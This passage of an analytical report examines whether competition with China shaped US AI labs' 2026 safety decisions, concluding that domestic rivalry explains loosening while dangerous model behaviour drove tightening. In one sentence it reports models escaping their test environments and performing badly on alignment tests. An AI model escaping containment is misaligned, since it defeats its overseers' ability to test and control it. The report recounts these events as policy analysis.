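| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Stricter | None |
| June 2026 | Trump signs an order with a 30-day review | Looser than the draft | China |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Stricter | None |
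| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Stricter | None |

Companies that loosened their safety rules usually cited competition with other companies. The report that OpenAI had shortened its testing named only American rivals. This makes sense because the best Chinese models are months behind and OpenAI's most immediate competitors for customers are American. OpenAI would probably have cut its testing time even without Chinese competition.

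The remedies that companies proposed also suggest that China was not their main fear. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September he was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. He accepted that more attention to safety would have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. If the company had mainly feared China, a pause among American developers would have made the problem worse.

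Competition of either kind explains little about why companies became stricter. They acted after models showed dangerous abilities, escaped from their test environments or did badly on alignment tests. Employees' resignations and public warnings from former researchers added to the pressure on OpenAI. In September 2026, China published its goal of 9,800 EFLOPS, and OpenAI paused training and shelved a model. OpenAI would have been unlikely to slow down that month if national computing targets strongly and immediately affected release decisions.

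This evidence is biased, because companies tend to announce their caution, while news of haste mostly comes from leaks. Outsiders don't know how many models were released despite serious internal objections. Companies may also think about China more than they admit. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman describe AI development as a commercial and national matter as well as a human one, and write that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Better evidence would come from comparing how long each model was tested with how close its nearest American and Chinese competitors were at the time. That would require companies to publish when testing began and ended, which they rarely do.

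Competition with China has affected the US government more clearly than it has affected the companies, as Trump's reason for delaying the review order suggests. If China's computing targets make American AI releases less safe, they probably do so mainly by helping politicians argue for weaker rules, which leave companies freer to respond to their existing American competitors.
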